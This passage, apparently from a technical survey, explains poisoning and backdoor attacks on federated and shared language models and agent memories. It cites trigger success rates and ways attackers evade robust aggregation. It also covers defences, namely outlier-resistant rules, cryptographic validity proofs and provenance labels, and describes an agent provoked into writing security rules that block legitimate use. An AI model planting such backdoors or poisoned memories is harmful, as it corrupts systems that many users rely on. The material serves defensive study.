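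Everyone also depends on the processor manufacturers. AMD's root key certifies every AMD processor in these systems, so a mistake or dishonesty at AMD could affect several services at once. Requiring proof from two independent manufacturers reduces this risk, but only Apple describes doing so for its cloud service.

The public log protects users only if someone audits the programs in it, because a phone checks that a program is listed, not that it is safe. An auditor has to read the code and confirm that it clips each contribution, adds enough noise and stops when the privacy budget runs out. In Daly and colleagues' published example, the program will not run if ρ would exceed 0.58, equivalent to ε of about 7.9. An outsider can verify that limit even though the operator supplies other settings when the program starts.

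Google publishes instructions for inspecting these records and invites outside researchers to use them. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that a careless or malicious policy would weaken users' privacy, and promise only that auditors could detect it. Phones would upload data under such a policy until someone noticed and Google withdrew it.

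## Harmful contributions to a shared model or memory

Secure aggregation, differential privacy and sealed hardware limit what others can learn about the phone owner. They do little to stop another participant from sending something harmful, which then reaches everyone who uses the shared model or memory. The harm takes three main forms:

- Broken updates. A miscalibrated scanner or mislabelled records at one hospital can produce a bad update that nobody intended.
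- Attacks on quality. An attacker tries to make the shared model worse at everything.
- Backdoors. The model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen feature, called a trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. An assistant might recommend one taxi company whenever a request mentions the airport.

Byzantine clients are those that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. Attackers can train honestly on poisoned data or alter the update itself. Altering the update is more powerful because the altered update need not correspond to any real data.

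### How many bad clients it takes

Much of the early research assumed that attackers controlled a large share of clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues noted that leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of clients, and leading defences up to 50%. For Gboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers tested much smaller shares, and only attacks on the model's quality. The table shows the shared model's accuracy under plain averaging.

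| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Altered updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That is fair for poisoned data, but a loss of nine or ten points caused by one client in 10,000 is not small. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With a limit on the size of each update, for example, the loss is usually less than one point even when 1% of clients are bad. Two of the four researchers work at Google, which runs such systems.

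The cost of an attack also depends on whether the attacker needs real phones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates that a fake client costs about $1 and a compromised real one about $100. In a test with 3,400 honest clients and a size limit, 179 fake clients (5% of the total) lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and 1,458 (30%) lowered it by 17 points.

### Backdoors in language models

Recent work on language models has concentrated on backdoors, which an attacker may be able to plant without controlling any client. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assumed that honest clients had unknowingly collected poisoned examples from public sources. Ten clients trained adapters for 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions. When 2% of the examples were poisoned, the trigger worked more than 70% of the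 time. At 10%, it worked 93 to 99.5% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely fell. Even a common word such as "Firstly" could serve as the trigger.

Averaging clients' updates preserves a backdoor that many of them share but shrinks the parts that differ. If ten updates of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 0.32. If each also contains a backdoor component of length 0.3 in the same direction, that component keeps its full length in the average. The backdoor's success therefore depends heavily on how many clients are affected. With 10% poisoned examples, it worked less than 1% of the time when one client in ten was affected, and more than 60% of the time when four were.

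In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate attackers who controlled up to four of ten clients. In one test, the attackers trained Llama 2 to answer negatively when the input contained a trigger. After 20 rounds of plain averaging, five kinds of backdoor worked 44 to 92% of the time with the trigger and at most 3% without it. The evidence is less clear for attacks meant to make the model answer harmful requests, which weakened its refusals generally and so worked about as often without the trigger.

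### Rules that resist outliers

Most defences replace the average with a rule that one extreme update cannot dominate. Suppose five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100 for the same weight. The average is 20.8, so one client has moved the result far from the other four values.

- A size limit shrinks any update longer than a threshold. With a limit of 2, the 100 becomes 2 and the average is 1.2.
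- The median is the middle value, 1.0. The server calculates it separately for each weight.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, here 100 and 0.9, and averages the rest to get 1.03.
- Krum selects one client's whole update, the one closest to its nearest neighbours. To tolerate f bad clients among n, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. With n = 5 and f = 1, each 1.0 scores 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while 100 scores about 19,600, so Krum returns 1.0.

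These rules need enough honest clients. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f bad ones, so it cannot protect four hospitals against even one. The rules also fail against an attacker who stays within the normal range. If the fifth client sends 1.1 in every round, there is no basis for rejecting it.

*FedGraph* looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously similar, since attackers planting the same backdoor produce more similar updates than honest clients with different data. The server links any two clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each client by its position in the resulting network, and drops those that do not fit the majority group. In the negative-answer test, this caught 95.5% of bad updates and wrongly dropped 2.3% of honest ones. Two older methods, FLAME and FreqFed, caught 16% and 23% of bad updates and dropped about half of the honest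 ones. Adding enough noise for a privacy budget of 3 stopped every backdoor but made the model's output nonsense.

An attacker who knows *FedGraph*'s rule could try to evade it by making its clients' updates differ. When clients' data varied most, detection of one backdoor fell to 56%. The trained models also seem to have been poor. Perplexity was 353 with *FedGraph* and above 100,000 with plain averaging, while even the small GPT-2 model in the earlier compression tests reached 31.

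FreqFed performed much better in tests by Zhao, Hu and Liu, where both it and Krum kept backdoors near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data. Every defence they tried failed once most clients held poisoned data. Their clients had similar data, whereas Chen, Xu and colleagues gave clients different data, which may explain much of the difference in FreqFed's results. *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that harmful updates are harder to tell apart from honest ones when honest clients differ.

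### What the rules cost honest clients

A rule that discards outliers also discards updates from honest participants with unusual data. If the fifth client in the example were a hospital that sent 3.0 because it treats rare cases, the median would still be 1.0 and its patients' data would have no effect on that weight.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured this on three real medical datasets, each divided among four or six hospitals or regions. The table compares accuracy without an attacker on one of these datasets, skin images from six centres, with Shejwalkar and colleagues' results for 1,000 simulated clients with uneven data. For the skin images, the size limit applies to each update's distance from a reference point, a variant called centred clipping.

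| Rule | 1,000 clients, small photos | Six centres, skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.6% | 49.6% |
| Size limit | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 46.5% |
| Median | 84.2% | 44.3% |
| Krum | 46.9% | 23.2% |

The clients whose updates lie furthest from the rest lose influence, whatever their size. On heart-disease data, this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 30 training patients. On the skin images, it was the largest centre, which held 53% of the training images but, under the median, had about half the influence an equal split would have given it.

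If the median is weighted by the amount of data, a centre with more than half of the weight always supplies the middle value, so its update becomes the result and the other five centres contribute nothing. When that centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to guessing. Malkani recommends trimming or selecting updates by number of clients before applying weights.

With one attacker, robust rules cut the average loss on the skin images from 9.4 points to between 2.2 and 5.5. On the heart data, with only four hospitals, they reached about the same accuracy as plain averaging. Part of the loss under robust rules comes from missing data. When the largest skin-image centre attacked, unweighted robust rules lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its honest images were gone, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack itself.

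Robust rules can even help a subtle attacker. In one attack on the heart data, the attacker set each number one standard deviation from the honest average. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital hardly changed under plain averaging but fell by 9.5 points under the median.

Simple filters that reject updates based on their size can harm the people a model already serves worst. *FUSE* (2026) examined systems that give more weight to clients with high error. One filter based on update length caught 61 to 69% of harmful updates, but it also rejected 22 to 36% of honest updates from the fifth of clients with the highest error, and 92% under the worst attack. The paper's own filter rejected at most 10% of these honest updates and caught at least 86% of the harmful ones.

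### When the server cannot look

Most of these defences conflict with secure aggregation. If masks hide the five updates in the example, the server learns only that they add up to 104. It can calculate the average, 20.8, but the median requires the separate values and Krum requires the distances between them.

Clients can work out the distances together without revealing their updates, but this takes a lot of traffic. In the scheme in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), each client's traffic grows with the size of the update times the square of the number of clients, which might be manageable for five hospitals but not for 5,000 phones. *SLVR* (2025) goes beyond checking the size of updates, using joint computation on hidden data to test whether each one improves accuracy on data held by other clients.

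A size limit is easier to combine with secrecy because each client can apply it alone. Differential privacy already requires this clipping, but a dishonest phone can skip it, and the masks would hide the omission. To show that it complied, the client can send its hidden update with a validity proof, a cryptographic proof that the update's length is within the limit, which reveals nothing else.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) builds such proofs into secure aggregation with one server. It takes three rounds of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for the closest earlier protocol. For an update of about 1,000 numbers, a client needs about one second of computation on a laptop processor and sends 166 KB. For about 16,000 numbers, it needs about 15 seconds and sends 660 KB. At that rate, a client sending the 76 MB adapter from earlier sections, which has 19 million numbers, would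 need nearly five hours of computation and would send about 600 MB. Ma and colleagues consider large language models out of scope.

Proofs are much more efficient if two independent servers share the work. *PINE*, a protocol from Apple and Ariel University (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023), splits each update into two random-looking parts that add up to the real one, and sends one part to each server. The servers can then check the update's squared length, which is the sum of its squared numbers, without seeing the update.

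This arithmetic wraps around, as it does with masks, which can make a long update look short. If numbers wrap at 101, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which becomes 0 and passes any limit. *PINE* therefore also multiplies each entry by a random −1, 0 or 1 and adds up the results. A long update usually gives a larger total than a short one, so repeating the test reveals updates that are too long. This adds 22% to a client's traffic for 10,000 numbers and 0.13% for 10 million, compared with more than 1,500% for earlier exact methods. The updates stay private only if the two servers don't cooperate.

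If clients take part anonymously, ten rejected updates could come from ten careless clients or one persistent attacker, so rejecting updates is not enough. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) adds accountability to *PINE*. One committee can link confirmed faults to the same unknown client, and another can help identify that client only after a set number of faults. The extra work takes a client about 2 milliseconds and a server about 3. *VeilFL* does not address harmful updates within the size limit.

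Updates that stay within the size limit can still do damage. If 5,000 phones each send an update with a length of at most 1, fifty attackers working together can move the average by 0.01 per round. If the honest average has a length of 0.1, they can undo only a tenth of its progress. But honest clients' updates may not counteract a backdoor that their own data never triggers, so its effect could build up over many rounds. Rothblum and colleagues acknowledge that no method prevents poisoning completely.

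### Checks inside sealed hardware

A program in a TEE can read every update, apply the median or another rule, and release only the result. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), adding updates in a TEE takes less work from clients than cryptographic protocols. The server still has to run the rule, and Krum compares every pair of updates, which is about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 phones.

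Clients can also use TEEs. Daly and colleagues describe Intel's OpenFL, in which each client trains inside a TEE and the server accepts the update only after checking which code ran. In Google's newer Gboard system, phones upload data and the approved program calculates the updates, so clients cannot alter them. Neither design stops a client from supplying poisoned data. Google's staff cannot read the uploads to look for it, so any filter has to be part of the approved program.

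### Planted lessons

When agents share text, a single planted note can do harm as soon as another agent reads it, whereas a bad model update must still have an effect after being averaged with other updates. Yang and colleagues point out that a shared tool description is an instruction to every agent that reads it.

An attacker can plant harmful content in an agent's memory without direct access to it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, models how text returned by a tool enters the session record, passes into memory, and comes back in later sessions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) cites earlier tests in which planted memories changed what agents did in later tasks. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that when coworkers share an assistant, one person's messages can influence its answers to everyone else.

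The weakness is in how agents write memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that an agent reads its user's requests, web pages and tool results together, then condenses them without separating trusted sources from untrusted ones. A harmful step can also enter a skill, and the agent may refine that step along with the rest of the procedure over several sessions.

Defensive lessons can also cause harm. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own security rules after seeing an attack. An attacker can provoke it into writing a rule that keeps blocking the original attack but, like a strict outlier rule, also blocks legitimate use, causing a lasting loss of service.

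### Keeping planted lessons out

A provenance label, which records where a lesson came from, lets an agent treat what it learned from a web page differently from what it learned from its owner. The agent has to keep the label when it condenses its notes. The label doesn't show whether the lesson is true, and if it names the contributor, it may reveal that this person uses a particular clinic. Linking faults without naming contributors, as *VeilFL* does for model updates, might help.

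A system can review a lesson before it reaches other agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping new entries in an untrusted store until the software around the model, rather than the model itself, promotes them. Yang and colleagues' support threshold requires several records behind each lesson. This would stop a single planted note, but a dishonest client can invent the records.

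An acceptance gate that tests lessons on a client's own tasks is weak against triggers, which make a lesson do harm only in certain tasks. If a lesson does harm in one task out of 1,000, a test on 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of never including the trigger. Even if the trigger appears, the test can miss the harm. For example, if the lesson makes the assistant copy a booking to a stranger, the booking still succeeds and the measured success rate does not change.

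A system can limit what a lesson triggers without detecting the attack. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* limits trusted, automatically loaded memory to structured entries with little authority. A lesson about the clinic's form could then contain only the website, the field and the required format, with no place for an instruction to send data elsewhere. The assistant could also ask its owner before making any payment or sending any message that a shared lesson suggests. Structured entries make memory less flexible. They can easily hold a note about country codes, but may not be able to hold a procedure with several steps and exceptions, like the production-planning skill described earlier.
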